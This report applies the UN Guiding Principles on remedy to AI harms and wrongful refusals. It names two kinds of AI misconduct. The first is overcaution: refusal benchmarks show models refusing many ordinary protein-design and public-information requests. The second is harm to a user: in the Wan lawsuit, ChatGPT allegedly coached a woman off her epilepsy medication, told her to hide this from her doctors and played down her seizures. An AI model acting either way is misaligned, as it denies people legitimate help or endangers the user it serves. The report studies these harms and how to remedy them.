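# Grievance mechanisms and remedy for people harmed by AI outputs or wrongful refusals

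## What the UN Guiding Principles ask of a company when people are harmed

A grievance mechanism is a regular procedure for complaining of harm and seeking a remedy. Mining companies, garment factories and development banks run such procedures, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models have reason to run them too. A model can produce a false accusation against a named person, or a sexual image of somebody who has never used the model. It can also wrongly refuse a request and leave the user without important help. People harmed in these ways may want an explanation, a correction, an apology or money, and they need a way to ask for it.

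The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) is the main international standard for how a company should respond when people are harmed. It predates the present generation of AI models and does not mention them, but it applies to every business, whatever its size, sector or country.

The Principles came out of a long argument about whether human rights law, which binds states, has any bearing on companies. According to the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR, 2024), the question had become pressing by the 1970s, but there was little sign of agreement in the following decades. In 2005 the UN Secretary-General appointed Professor John Ruggie as Special Representative to clarify the standards. Ruggie presented the "Protect, Respect and Remedy" framework in 2008, and then 31 principles to implement it, each with a short commentary. The Human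 Rights Council, the UN's main intergovernmental body for human rights, endorsed the principles unanimously in June 2011.

### The three pillars and their legal standing

The framework rests on three pillars:

- States have a duty to protect people against human rights abuse by others, including companies.
- Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. They should avoid infringing them, and should address any harm in which they have a part.
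- People whose rights a company has harmed must have access to an effective remedy.

The remedy pillar mostly addresses states, which provide courts and public complaints bodies. It applies to companies through Principle 29, which covers their own complaints procedures, and Principle 31, which sets out what makes such procedures effective. A company's responsibility to help put right the harm it has done is in Principle 22, part of the second pillar.

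The Guiding Principles are not binding law for companies, so Principle 22 on its own gives nobody a claim in court. The text says it should not be read as creating new obligations under international law. The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), an official guide to the second pillar, adds that human rights treaties generally place no direct legal obligations on companies, so their liability depends largely on national law.

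States, by contrast, already have a binding duty to give victims an effective remedy under treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, as OHCHR points out. Legislators and judges also increasingly refer to the Principles, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has revised its guidelines for multinational companies to match them.

A company's responsibility to respect human rights exists whether or not the state does its part, and "over and above compliance with national laws". These rights include at least those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two Covenants of 1966 and the core labour principles of the International Labour Organization, and range from privacy and free expression to health and work. A small company may use simpler procedures than a large one, but if its product does severe harm, its measures must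 match the harm. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible.

### Cause, contribute, directly linked

A company's responsibilities depend on how it is connected to the harm. Under Principle 13, it should avoid causing or contributing to harm through its own activities, and address such harm when it occurs. It should also try to prevent or reduce harm directly linked to its operations, products or services through a business relationship, even if it did not contribute to it.

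The commentary defines "activities" to include omissions as well as actions, so a company can be responsible for what it fails to do. OHCHR's 2012 guide still described an adverse human rights impact as the effect of an action that removes or reduces someone's ability to enjoy their rights. The 2024 guide changed "action" to "action or omission", which matters for complaints that a company withheld something.

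Suppose a textile mill pours untreated dye into a river that supplies a village with water, and villagers fall ill. The mill has caused the harm. A clothing brand that doubled its order a week before the deadline, knowing the mill could only deliver by exceeding the capacity of its treatment plant, has contributed to it. A second brand buys from the mill on reasonable terms, under a contract that forbids untreated discharge. It has neither caused nor contributed to the harm, but the harm is directly linked to its products because the mill makes its shirts.

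Ruggie (2016) wrote in a letter five years after the endorsement that "a different responsibility is attached to each situation." The mill should stop polluting and provide a remedy or cooperate in one. The brand that doubled its order should stop contributing, press the mill to reduce whatever harm remains, and also provide or cooperate in remedy. In a draft paper, the law firm Debevoise and the consultancy Enodo (2017) interpret this as remedy to the extent of the company's contribution, which would make the brand responsible for part of the remedy.

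Under Principle 22, the brand with the careful contract does not owe the villagers a remedy, though the commentary allows it to take a role in one. It should use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the wrongful practices of the business causing the harm. It could threaten to move its orders, or help pay for a larger treatment plant. If it has too little leverage, it should seek more, perhaps by acting with the mill's other customers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after assessing how doing so would affect people's rights, including those of the mill's workers. As long as it stays, it should be able to show what it is doing about the pollution, and it must accept any reputational, financial or legal consequences.

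The boundary between contributing to a harm and being directly linked to it determines whether the complainant can expect anything from a company beyond pressure on somebody else. The Principles give no test for where contribution begins. Debevoise and Enodo argued that companies and the people they affect need a precise, shared understanding of the terms, because reputational, legal and financial risks follow from them.

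### When a company owes remedy, and when it should listen

Under Principle 22, a company that finds it has caused or contributed to harm should "provide for or cooperate in" remedy through legitimate processes. According to the commentary, the company should engage actively in remedy, alone or with others, and cases involving alleged crimes will typically require it to cooperate with the courts.

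The word "identify" has an obvious weakness, because a company that denies its part in a harm has, by its own account, identified nothing and owes nothing. For contested allegations, the commentary refers to the procedures in the third pillar, which includes Principle 29.

Under Principle 29, a company should establish or take part in an operational-level grievance mechanism, which people can use directly if the company's activities may affect them. The company typically runs the mechanism, alone or with others. People can complain before anyone has established whether the company caused or contributed to the harm, and they do not have to try other forms of recourse first. A complaint need not allege a human rights abuse, so a villager could complain simply about the colour of the water.

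According to the commentary, such a mechanism helps the company learn about harms that its own checks have missed and repair them early, before they compound. OHCHR illustrates the risk of a narrower design with communities whose complaints about noise, dust or jobs a company persistently ignores. They may come to feel that disrupting operations is the only way to get the company's attention, and people can get hurt in the confrontation that follows.

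OHCHR's goal is for anyone whose rights the company has harmed, or may harm, to have a complaint channel they trust. A company that cannot serve everyone at once should begin with those most at risk of severe or irreversible harm. It may turn away clearly vexatious complaints, but OHCHR regards these as rare and warns that one that looks vexatious may hide a genuine complaint. Smaller companies can join a shared mechanism instead of building their own, but they keep their responsibility when they do.

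### Support desks, bug reports, whistleblower lines and courts

Most companies already have several ways for people to contact them, some of which look like grievance mechanisms. Whatever it is called, a grievance mechanism must let people raise a harm with the company and seek a remedy. According to OHCHR, a human resources office that hears employees' complaints can count, as can a social media company's process for complaints about abusive content, even if nobody designed it with human rights in mind.

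Customer support usually falls short of this because it deals with customers about the service they bought, and the villager bought nothing from the mill. If the support desk accepted her complaint anyway, looked into it and could offer her something, it would be a grievance mechanism even if the company called it customer support.

Bug reporting exists to repair the product. It can help a company discover harm, but it does not require the company to fix the defect or provide any remedy to people the defect has already hurt.

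Whistleblower lines come closer to qualifying as grievance mechanisms. According to OHCHR, they typically serve to catch breaches of law or company policy that endanger the business. Many are open only to employees, and some offer the person harmed no realistic route to a remedy. A more broadly designed line could qualify, and even a narrow one can give a company useful experience to build on.

The UN defines a grievance mechanism as any routine process, judicial or not, for raising complaints of business-related abuse and seeking remedy. The term covers both courts and a company's own procedure, which the UN calls an operational-level mechanism. Courts can impose criminal penalties and their orders are more likely to be enforceable, whereas the outcome of a company's procedure usually rests on a voluntary commitment and often stays confidential. The company's procedure may be quicker and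 cheaper, and it is closer to the staff who understand what went wrong. The UN puts courts at the core of access to remedy and states in its commentary on Principle 29 that companies should not use their own mechanisms to keep people out of court.

### Forms of remedy

"Remedy" refers both to the process of putting a harm right and to what the person gets at the end of it. The United Nations commentary on Principle 25 lists apologies, restitution, rehabilitation, financial and non-financial compensation, punitive sanctions such as fines, and measures to prevent further harm, such as injunctions or guarantees of non-repetition. OHCHR sorts these outcomes into the five categories that international legal texts often use. Applied to the mill, they would look something like this:

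| Form of remedy | What it does | At the mill |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution | Restores people to their situation before the harm | The mill cleans the river and the wells |
| Compensation | Pays for harm that has an economic measure | The mill covers lost earnings and the cost of illness |
| Rehabilitation | Helps people recover, through medical, psychological, legal or social services | The mill funds a clinic for those who fell ill |
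| Satisfaction | Ends a continuing abuse, acknowledges the facts, apologises or punishes | The directors admit publicly what happened; a regulator fines the mill |
| Guarantees of non-repetition | Change laws, policies or practices so that the harm does not recur | The mill enlarges its treatment plant and lets outsiders test the water |

A harm may need several of these remedies at once. When someone has lost their dignity, for instance, OHCHR thinks an acknowledgement and an apology are likely to matter alongside any money. It also says that remedy should be adequate, effective and prompt. An adequate remedy is proportionate to the harm and to the blame. An effective one ends the abuse and puts people back, as nearly as possible, where they would have been without it. The company should consult the people affected about what they need, because it is not the best judge of any of this.

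The United Nations' 2012 guide counts a harm as irremediable to the extent that nobody can restore the person to a position at least equivalent to the one they held before. Compensation affects that judgment only to the extent that it can help restore them to such a position.

### The eight effectiveness criteria

A bad grievance procedure can leave people worse off by raising hopes it cannot meet and adding a sense of disrespect to the original injury. Principle 31 therefore lists the criteria that make a non-judicial mechanism effective. Ruggie's team tested an early set of these criteria in a pilot project and then revised it. The first seven criteria apply to every non-judicial mechanism, public or private, and the eighth applies only to operational-level mechanisms. OHCHR describes them as "a floor, not a ceiling" and warns operators against picking only the easy ones, since failing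 one criterion tends to damage the others.

The criteria are fairly abstract, and much of the practical detail comes from OHCHR's Accountability and Remedy Project, which began in 2014. Its third phase covered private mechanisms and led to OHCHR's *Improving accountability and access to remedy for victims* (2020). The research for that report included more than 100 interviews with people who had used, run or studied such mechanisms, and a review of over 600 events, news reports and grievances. It found that few of the mechanisms were fulfilling their intended role and that the remedies they gave were "usually partial at best". The guidance therefore had few examples of good practice to draw on, and it was published before chatbots were widely used. OHCHR (2021) condensed it into a list of practical suggestions but noted that the full report remains the authoritative version.

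A grievance mechanism should be **legitimate**, meaning that the groups it is intended for can trust it and that it is accountable for running the process fairly. This accountability is partly meant to stop either side from interfering. One test in OHCHR's list is whether the mechanism controls its own budget and decides for itself which complaints to accept. At an AI developer, a related question is whether the staff who decide a complaint report to the same managers who wrote the policy or shipped the model behind it.

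An **accessible** mechanism should be known to all the groups it is meant for and give adequate help to those who face particular barriers. The UN includes language, literacy, cost, distance and fear of reprisal among these barriers. The mechanism should not require anyone to waive the right to seek a remedy elsewhere. OHCHR adds that if a company does use a waiver, it should never block criminal proceedings or a victim's part in them. A developer has to ask whether someone who has no account, and who may have heard of the model only because of what it produced about them, could find the complaint form and use it in their own language.

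A **predictable** mechanism has "a clear and known procedure with an indicative time frame for each stage". People should also know which types of process and outcome are available, and how they can monitor whether the company carries out the outcome. The simplest test is whether the company publishes the time frames. OHCHR's 2024 guide also expects similar facts to produce similar results. For a developer that handles very large numbers of complaints, a useful test is whether two people with the same complaint would get the same answer.

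**Equitable.** Complainants should have reasonable access to the information, advice and expertise they need to take part on "fair, informed and respectful terms". A company nearly always knows more than the person complaining and can pay for better advice. OHCHR's test is whether the parties can obtain the relevant information and comment on it before any material decision, including whether to admit the complaint. At the end, they should receive a record with reasons. It is difficult for a developer to decide how much to disclose about the disputed output, filter or rule to someone who cannot inspect the system.

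The mechanism should be **transparent**. It should keep the parties informed about the progress of their case, and publish enough about its performance to build confidence and meet any public interest at stake. OHCHR suggests regularly publishing the number and types of complaints, the outcomes, the average duration, and the number rejected, with the grounds. In its 2024 guide, OHCHR warns that figures without analysis can raise legitimate doubts about the company's commitment. One test for an AI developer is whether an outsider could work out from its reports how many people complained of harm and why it rejected some of their complaints.

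To be **rights-compatible**, a mechanism should produce outcomes and remedies that accord with internationally recognized human rights, even if the complainant never mentioned rights, as many do not. This is the only one of the eight criteria that is directly about what people get, so good procedure cannot make up for failing it. OHCHR checks whether the company has consulted the people affected about the type of remedy and how it will be delivered, and whether there is a plan in case the company does not deliver. Remedies can also cause harm. If a developer responds to one person's complaint by making its model refuse a whole subject, the developer needs to know whose access to information it has reduced.

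A grievance mechanism should be **a source of continuous learning**, with lessons used to improve the mechanism and prevent future grievances and harms. OHCHR's test is whether the operator records the frequency, patterns and causes of complaints, broken down finely enough to show which groups are harmed. The records then have to reach people who can act on them. At an AI developer, these would be the teams that train the model and set its refusal rules, so an assessment should check whether complaints reach those teams.

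A grievance mechanism should be **based on engagement and dialogue**. The company should consult the groups who are to use the mechanism about its design and performance, and should focus on dialogue to resolve complaints. The reason given in the United Nations commentary is that a company cannot legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide the outcome alone. It should seek an agreed solution, and if a case needs a ruling, a legitimate and independent third party should make it. Anyone assessing a mechanism can check whether the company consults these groups regularly and has an outside adjudicator available. According to OHCHR, research suggests that the quality of consultation at the design stage matters more than anything else to whether people will trust and use a mechanism. A developer whose model can affect almost anyone would first have to work out whom to consult.

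## Who is harmed by an AI output, and which company owes remedy

An AI output can harm the user who relied on it, a person it describes or depicts, or someone a user injures with the model's help. A pattern across many outputs can also harm a whole group. These four kinds of complainant differ most in what they know about the output, and so in what they can put in a complaint. Which company owes them a remedy depends on who built, sold and ran the model, and complainants often don't know any of this.

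### What each complainant can know

A user who acted on bad advice usually has the best evidence, because the conversation is in her account. But she relied on the advice because she could not tell it was wrong, and she may find out only after the damage is done. She also cannot see what instructions the company gave the model, or whether other people got the same answer. If the harm was very severe, she may be unable to complain, and relatives who never saw the conversation have to do it for her.

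A person described or depicted in an AI output may never have used the model. Unlike the company, she knows that the accusation is false or that she never posed for the picture. But she can rarely tell who asked for the output, what they typed, how many people received it or whether the model will produce it again. When users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people, those people could at least find the pictures that circulated publicly. Someone may never learn that a chatbot gave a false answer about them in a private conversation.

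People harmed by another person's use of AI know the least about whether AI was involved. Someone who loses her savings to a fraudulent email cannot tell whether a model drafted it. The proof is in the sender's account, which the company has good privacy reasons not to show her. Users can also harm others without meaning to. *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025), by the non-profit consultancy BSR, gives the example of a paralegal who uses an AI tool to prepare court papers and whose client bears the consequences of any mistakes.

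Each member of a group may see only one output, which may look unremarkable. A rejected job applicant cannot see how the recruiting tool ranked everybody else. BSR also mentions old medical data that underestimated women's pain and can skew models trained on it, but no single patient could detect that from her own answer. Detecting these patterns requires comparing many outputs, and the company is best placed to do so.

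People who do not know that an AI system affected them can hardly complain about it. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) identifies the lack of transparency about where organisations use AI as a key obstacle to remedy. The Working Group wants companies and public authorities to notify people both before and after deploying an AI system. It also recommends shifting the burden of proof from the individual to the company or authority. It points to a gap in the European Union's AI Act, which gives a right to complain to the EU's AI Office about upstream providers but does not provide for public interest organisations to do so.

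### Attribution along the chain

BSR divides the chain behind an AI product into five parts: suppliers of training data, the developer that trains the model, vendors that build products on it (which BSR calls "downstream developers"), companies that offer those products to people, and the users. Vendors and their business customers are both deployers, but they can repair different things. One company may have several roles. For ChatGPT, OpenAI has every role except the user's.

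BSR interprets the Guiding Principles to mean that a company causes a harm when its actions alone are enough to create it, as when an employer designs and uses a hiring tool biased against minorities. A company contributes to a harm when it enables or encourages someone else to cause it, as a vendor might by releasing an image app with nothing to stop users from making nude pictures of real people. Other companies in the chain are generally at least directly linked to the harm, because the product depends on what each of them supplied.

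BSR therefore expects that users and deployers will usually cause the harm, and that developers will seldom cause it alone. When an AI tool reproduces racial stereotypes, the data, the training and the product design may all have contributed, and it may be impossible to isolate one cause. Apps designed to "undress" people in photographs are one exception, because they violate rights even when people use them as intended.

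Most disputes about a developer will therefore be over whether it contributed to the harm or is only directly linked to it. Of the two, only a contributor owes the complainant a remedy. BSR looks mainly at whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it had adequate safeguards. A company with adequate safeguards is more likely to be directly linked than to have contributed.

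BSR's rule partly defines a boundary that the Principles leave open, and it rewards companies for preventing harm, but it puts complainants at a disadvantage. Two people could suffer the same injury from two different models, and only one would get a remedy, because the companies' safeguards differed in ways neither person could see. The company holds the evidence on whether its safeguards were adequate and has an interest in finding that they were. BSR's members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and its rule suits large companies with big safety teams. Having someone outside the company judge the safeguards would be fairer to complainants.

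### When a developer's own chatbot invents a falsehood

Suppose somebody asks a developer's own chatbot about a local teacher, and it falsely answers that he went to prison for theft. The developer trained the model, chose how it behaves by default and runs the service that delivered the answer, and nobody else made the accusation. On BSR's test, the developer's actions seem sufficient on their own to have caused the harm, whether or not a court would call the answer defamation.

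The user's question prompted the false answer, and the developer may cite this in its defence, but she supplied only a name. If she had asked for an invented scandal, or had worked around the model's safeguards to get one, she would be the main cause, and the developer's responsibility would depend on how easy it had made this. If she believed the answer and posted it online, she would share responsibility for spreading the falsehood but not for inventing it. None of this weakens the teacher's complaint against the developer, because the teacher prompted nothing. The developer's defence is stronger when the complainant is the user and steered the conversation himself.

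Developers also warn users that chatbots make mistakes. The teacher never saw that warning, and a neighbour who did may avoid him anyway. The warning gives the company a stronger defence against a user who relied on the answer, since she could have checked it, but it also shows that the company foresaw errors. Sen argues in *When AI chatbots become advisors, who is responsible when things go wrong?* that a disclaimer does not automatically settle questions about product design or foreseeable risks, and that a harmful outcome does not automatically prove negligence.

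According to BSR, developers can make invented answers rarer but cannot eliminate them, so a developer might claim to have done everything possible. That would be a good defense against a charge of contributing to harm, but BSR does not make the same allowance for a company that caused the harm. Even a very careful developer would therefore owe the teacher a remedy, though perhaps only a correction.

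The developer's position is stronger if another company deployed the model. For example, if a newspaper offers the model to readers as a research tool, the newspaper chose that use, could have tested it and can take it down. BSR also explains that developers cannot block every harmful output in advance, because whether an output is harmful can depend on the use. A learning app for children should never produce "I will kill you", but a tool for writing fiction may need to. Deployers also cannot always shift the blame to the software. BSR notes that a tribunal held Air Canada liable after the airline's chatbot misinformed a customer about a discount.

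Still, if the model invents the same conviction for the teacher in every product, the newspaper can only filter out answers about him, so the developer has to correct the model. The newspaper may have caused the damage to his reputation among its own readers, but the developer will have contributed to it unless its safeguards were adequate. BSR thinks a developer can do almost nothing about an open model, which anyone can download and alter, once others have copied it. The complaint would then have to be about the decision to release the model.

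### The death of Bowen Wan

On 27 October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California court. Wan had epilepsy and died in February. Her parents allege that ChatGPT, then running the GPT-4o model, coached her into giving up the medicine that controlled her seizures. Their allegations are unproven, and the medical findings do not establish that ChatGPT caused her death, according to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*.

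Her parents give the following account. Amazon had told Wan it was cutting her job, and she feared that the drug, lamotrigine, was affecting her speech in interviews. In January she asked ChatGPT about reducing her dose of 400 milligrams a day. The chatbot first recommended medical supervision, but then gave her a plan to reduce the dose to zero in about 25 days and advised her not to tell her doctors. When she described confusion and missing time, it attributed these to her brain adjusting. On 9 February she reported a seizure, and it encouraged her to keep reducing the dose. The medical examiner estimated that she died on 12 February and gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

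The *New York Times* reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and ChatGPT. It found that she had expressed concern about the taper at least 158 times, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death*.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called her story "incredibly heartbreaking". He said that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, that Wan had used a version no longer available, and that newer versions are better at recognising when somebody needs urgent help. OpenAI had announced GPT-4o's retirement on 29 January and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after Wan is estimated to have died.

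Wan was a user who relied on an output. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so it has no other company to blame. It could argue that she chose to take fewer tablets. That choice probably rules out "cause" under BSR's strict test, because the messages alone could not have harmed her. Contribution requires less. If the parents are right, ChatGPT made it easier for her to continue by supplying the schedule, a reason to hide it and reassurance when symptoms appeared. BSR defines contribution as one party enabling another to do harm. Here the other party was also the victim, which seems a poor reason for OpenAI to owe her less.

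OpenAI may have been able to foresee this. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, a trait researchers call sycophancy. Sen cites a study in *Science* in which 11 models endorsed the user's position 49 per cent more often than people did. That study came out in March 2026, after Wan had died, but BSR had described the trait in February 2025 and traced it partly to training that rewards the answers people prefer. The chatbot also allegedly began by recommending that a doctor be involved, which suggests that OpenAI had anticipated requests of this kind.

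According to TRT Haber's *ChatGPT'nin yanlış yönlendirmesi sonucu nöbet geçirerek ölen kadının ebeveynleri OpenAI'a dava açtı*, the parents argue that OpenAI could have attached a warning to every prompt. It is hard to know whether a warning would have helped, because by their own account ChatGPT first recommended a doctor, then undermined that advice for weeks. They also allege that OpenAI lacked suitable safeguards for conversations in Chinese, the language Wan used. If so, other Chinese-speaking users were also at risk, and one person's complaint could have exposed a harm to a group.

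OpenAI's response mostly concerns future users. Retiring GPT-4o may prevent similar harm, but it doesn't compensate Wan's parents or explain to them what went wrong. They have asked for damages and an end to what they call the unlicensed practice of medicine. Wan had told the chatbot about her worries, but telling a chatbot counts as a complaint only if the company has built a way for the message to reach someone who can act. Her parents were in China, and they allege that by 2025 she was speaking to them less.

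### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the town's secondary school, and shot herself.

OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its automated tools flagged conversations about mass violence. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI Hit With Barrage of Lawsuits Over Failure to Report School Shooter*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that human reviewers at the company had urged executives to warn the Canadian police. About a dozen employees reportedly joined the debate, and OpenAI's leaders decided only to deactivate the account.

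According to CityNews' *Family of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim files civil claim against OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI said that it had considered a referral to the police but that the activity did not indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company also said that Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening a second account.

The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived the Tumbler Ridge shooting with severe brain injuries, sued OpenAI in Canada in March and later joined six bereaved families in suing in California. Chiang (2026), in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, reported further claims in September by people who had been staff and students at the school. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, reported that the province has also sued over OpenAI's failure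 to notify the authorities. Altman had publicly apologised to the town before the California suits. In Engadget's *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI*, OpenAI said it had improved how it assesses and escalates threats of violence and how it detects repeat violators.

Van Rootselaar caused the deaths. OpenAI's part in them depends on two separate allegations. One, made by the Gebala family in Canada, is that ChatGPT gave her information and helped her plan the attack. If the conversations show this, OpenAI's product made the attack easier, and the company contributed to the deaths unless its safeguards were adequate. The ban on her first account is evidence that OpenAI had safeguards, but her second account suggests they were weak.

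The other allegation is that OpenAI knew enough to warn the police and chose not to. The families say it feared that reporting users might expose it to liability and affect its plans to go public. The Guiding Principles cover omissions, but under BSR's test an omission must enable or encourage someone else to cause the harm. OpenAI did not give Van Rootselaar a weapon or information by staying silent, but it left her at liberty when, the families argue, the authorities could have intervened.

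OpenAI has a real argument for not reporting every alarming conversation, since doing so would bring police attention to many people who would never hurt anyone. BSR asks companies to restrict one right, such as privacy, only where this is necessary and proportionate to protect another. But "imminent" is a very demanding threshold, and it will tend to miss plans that take months to carry out. OpenAI flagged the account about eight months before the attack. The company was also much more involved than a remote supplier, since its own staff had read the conversations and some of them reportedly thought the danger was real. That makes contribution the more convincing description of its role, though the Principles do not settle the question.

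No complaints procedure could have helped the families before the attack, because the decision about the account did not become public until late February. Gebala's lawyers said one purpose of the suit was "to learn the whole truth" about how and why the shooting happened. People in the families' position first need information the company holds about conversations they took no part in.

### A hospital, a vendor and a developer

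In both cases one company had trained the model and deployed it. When several companies share the work, it is harder to tell which of them should handle a complaint. Suppose a hospital offers heart patients an online assistant for questions after they go home. The hospital bought it from a vendor, which built it on a developer's model. A patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee, and the assistant says yes. The combination makes bleeding more likely, and he is soon back in hospital with a bleeding stomach.

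The patient should be able to complain to the hospital, which may be the only one of the three organizations he has heard of. It has his records and is responsible for his care whatever software it uses. The hospital is also the obvious choice to coordinate a remedy that needs several companies. BSR recommends that in such cases a single point of contact coordinate the remedy and tell the person what each company is doing, so that the companies cannot simply blame one another.

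The UN Working Group takes a similar position in its report, which covers organisations that buy and deploy AI without developing it. It expects them to run or join a grievance mechanism, give people understandable information about the AI systems they deal with, and encourage or require their suppliers to cooperate in remedy. The report is mainly about AI built for specific tasks, but these expectations make just as much sense for an assistant built on a general model.

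At first nobody knows where the fault lies. The model may give the same bad answer in every product. The vendor may have removed a caution to make the answers shorter, or the hospital may have failed to connect the assistant to its medication records. Each company can do something different about it:

| Company | What it can do for the patient | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Treat him, explain, apologise and pay compensation; contact other patients who may have had similar advice | Withdraw the assistant, or restrict it to questions about appointments |
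| Vendor | Hand over the conversation and the instructions behind it; share the cost | Add a check for dangerous drug combinations; restore the caution |
| Developer | Say whether the model has a known fault; share the cost if it contributed | Retrain the model or change its default behaviour; warn other vendors |

If the vendor removed the caution, the hospital probably caused the harm by giving its own patient dangerous advice, and the vendor contributed. The developer might be only directly linked to the harm, especially if it had told vendors to keep such cautions. If the model was at fault and the developer had not tested it on common drug combinations, the developer also contributed. The patient should not have to work this out before somebody deals with his complaint.

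The complaint can get lost at every step. The patient may think a nurse wrote the answer and complain about the nurse. If he mentions the assistant, the hospital may treat the matter as a clinical error, compensate him and never look at the software. BSR points out that deployers may lack the technical knowledge to understand software faults and explain them to upstream companies. Some deployers have no direct contact with the vendor because they bought the product through a reseller or an app marketplace.

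The vendor may have no channel for reports. If a report does get through, the vendor may add a filter to its own product and tell nobody, while assistants that other vendors have built on the same model keep recommending ibuprofen. BSR notes that a developer has no commercial need to deal with vendors beyond the sale, and often no way to monitor how people use its model. If the vendor does pass the report on, it will probably describe a missed drug interaction without mentioning that a man was bleeding and wanted an apology, so the developer could fix the bug without learning that it might owe him a remedy.

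Companies also have reasons to deny responsibility. The Working Group cites Spain's football league, which was fined over biometric identification in stadiums and responded that it was not responsible for processing the data.

BSR's recommendations would close some of these gaps. It recommends that vendors build a simple reporting tool into the product, open to users and other affected people, and tell them what happens to their reports. It also recommends that deployers regularly report problems to the vendor and that developers maintain two-way communication with vendors. These steps would get information to vendors and developers, but remedy also has to reach the person harmed, so the hospital needs to settle the terms before anything goes wrong. Its contract could require the vendor to hand over the conversation within days and get a reply from the developer, and could specify who pays.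 A small clinic may have no power to insist on such terms. The Working Group suggests that buyers act together, since many of them get their systems from the same developers.

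## When a refusal is wrongful

A model can also harm people by withholding an answer. A refusal occurs when a model or filter withholds what a user asked for, either openly or by quietly substituting something weaker. A refusal is wrongful if it misapplies the developer's rules, or if it follows a rule that unjustifiably harms someone's human rights.

### What users call a refusal

Users complain about refusals of several kinds, and one complaint may fit more than one row of this table:

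| What happened | Example | Is it wrongful? |
|---|---|---|
| The model or filter broke the developer's own rules | The rules allow questions about drug doses, but a filter blocks a nurse who asks one | Yes |
| The model correctly followed an unjustified rule | A rule bars every question about abortion law, even where abortion is legal | Yes, if it harms someone's rights |
| Refusals fall more heavily on one group | A medical question gets an answer in English but not in Zulu | Yes, unless the developer has a good reason for the difference |
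| The refusal is silent | The user gets a vague answer, or one from a weaker model, without being told | It depends on the reason, but the silence is a fault in itself |
| The refusal is justified but disappoints | A user wants working malware to take revenge on his employer | No |

Users often cannot tell whether a refusal comes from a mistake or a bad rule. In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) describes asking Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a magazine article about Lavender, an Israeli military AI system, and a think tank's report on AI in the Gaza war. Both were public. Copilot declined, citing "blocked content", and declined again when El Touny repeated the request later. The second refusal suggests a rule, but a filter can also make the same mistake twice, and only Microsoft could say which it was. A complaints procedure should therefore not expect users to say which kind of refusal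 they received.

A silent refusal is even harder to challenge, because the user may take a thin answer for the best one available and see no reason to complain. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* quotes an earlier policy from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that allowed the company to "block or modify model outputs" when a request broke its rules. ConductAtlas interprets this as permission to change answers without notice, though the quoted sentence leaves open whether users would be told. If the company instead tells the user that it has switched her to another model, she can decide whether the substitute is good enough.

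Some refusals annoy people even though the developer has done nothing wrong. El Touny reports that Google's Gemini declined to complete a learner's assignment but offered to explain the task and suggest references, as a good tutor would.

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, measured how much people dislike refusals using nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8 per cent of their comparisons, refusals on technical grounds, such as a lack of current data, won 16 per cent, and normal answers won 36 per cent. People minded ethical refusals less when the request was highly sensitive, or when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked.

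These votes show how users react to refusals but can't establish whether the refusals were wrong, because people who wanted help with something dangerous voted too. They suggest that a developer can make a justified refusal easier to accept without changing the decision. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) similarly cites user studies in which people generally preferred refusals that gave reasons and alternatives.

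### How often models refuse harmless requests

Early tests for mistaken refusals used safe questions that looked dangerous. XSTest had 250 such prompts in 2023, and OR-Bench extended the idea in 2024 to 80,000 prompts and 32 models. These tests are now mostly of historical interest. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, collected 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets, 5,914 of them harmless, and tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on them in August 2026. The models answered nearly all the prompts in the classic sets. This may overstate how well they avoid mistaken refusals, since developers have had years to train them on such questions.

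Jordan also tried each model's refused prompts, except the harmful ones, four more times in fresh conversations. Depending on the model, between 9 and 144 of these prompts got a refusal on some tries and an answer on others. Two users with the same question could therefore get different treatment by chance, which no sensible rule would require.

In specialist fields, some models refuse far more. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on protein design, which researchers use to develop drugs. It used 47 sets of three prompts. Each set kept the same task but changed the target, which was an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe such as the tuberculosis bacterium, or a toxin or protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. Each model received every prompt five times, and other models judged whether it had declined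 or deflected.

Overall, the models refused 20 per cent of the requests about ordinary human proteins, but the differences between them were enormous:

| Model | Developer | Refused, ordinary human protein | Refused, toxin or controlled pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 33.3% | 100% |
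| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 3.0% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 0.4% | 0.9% |

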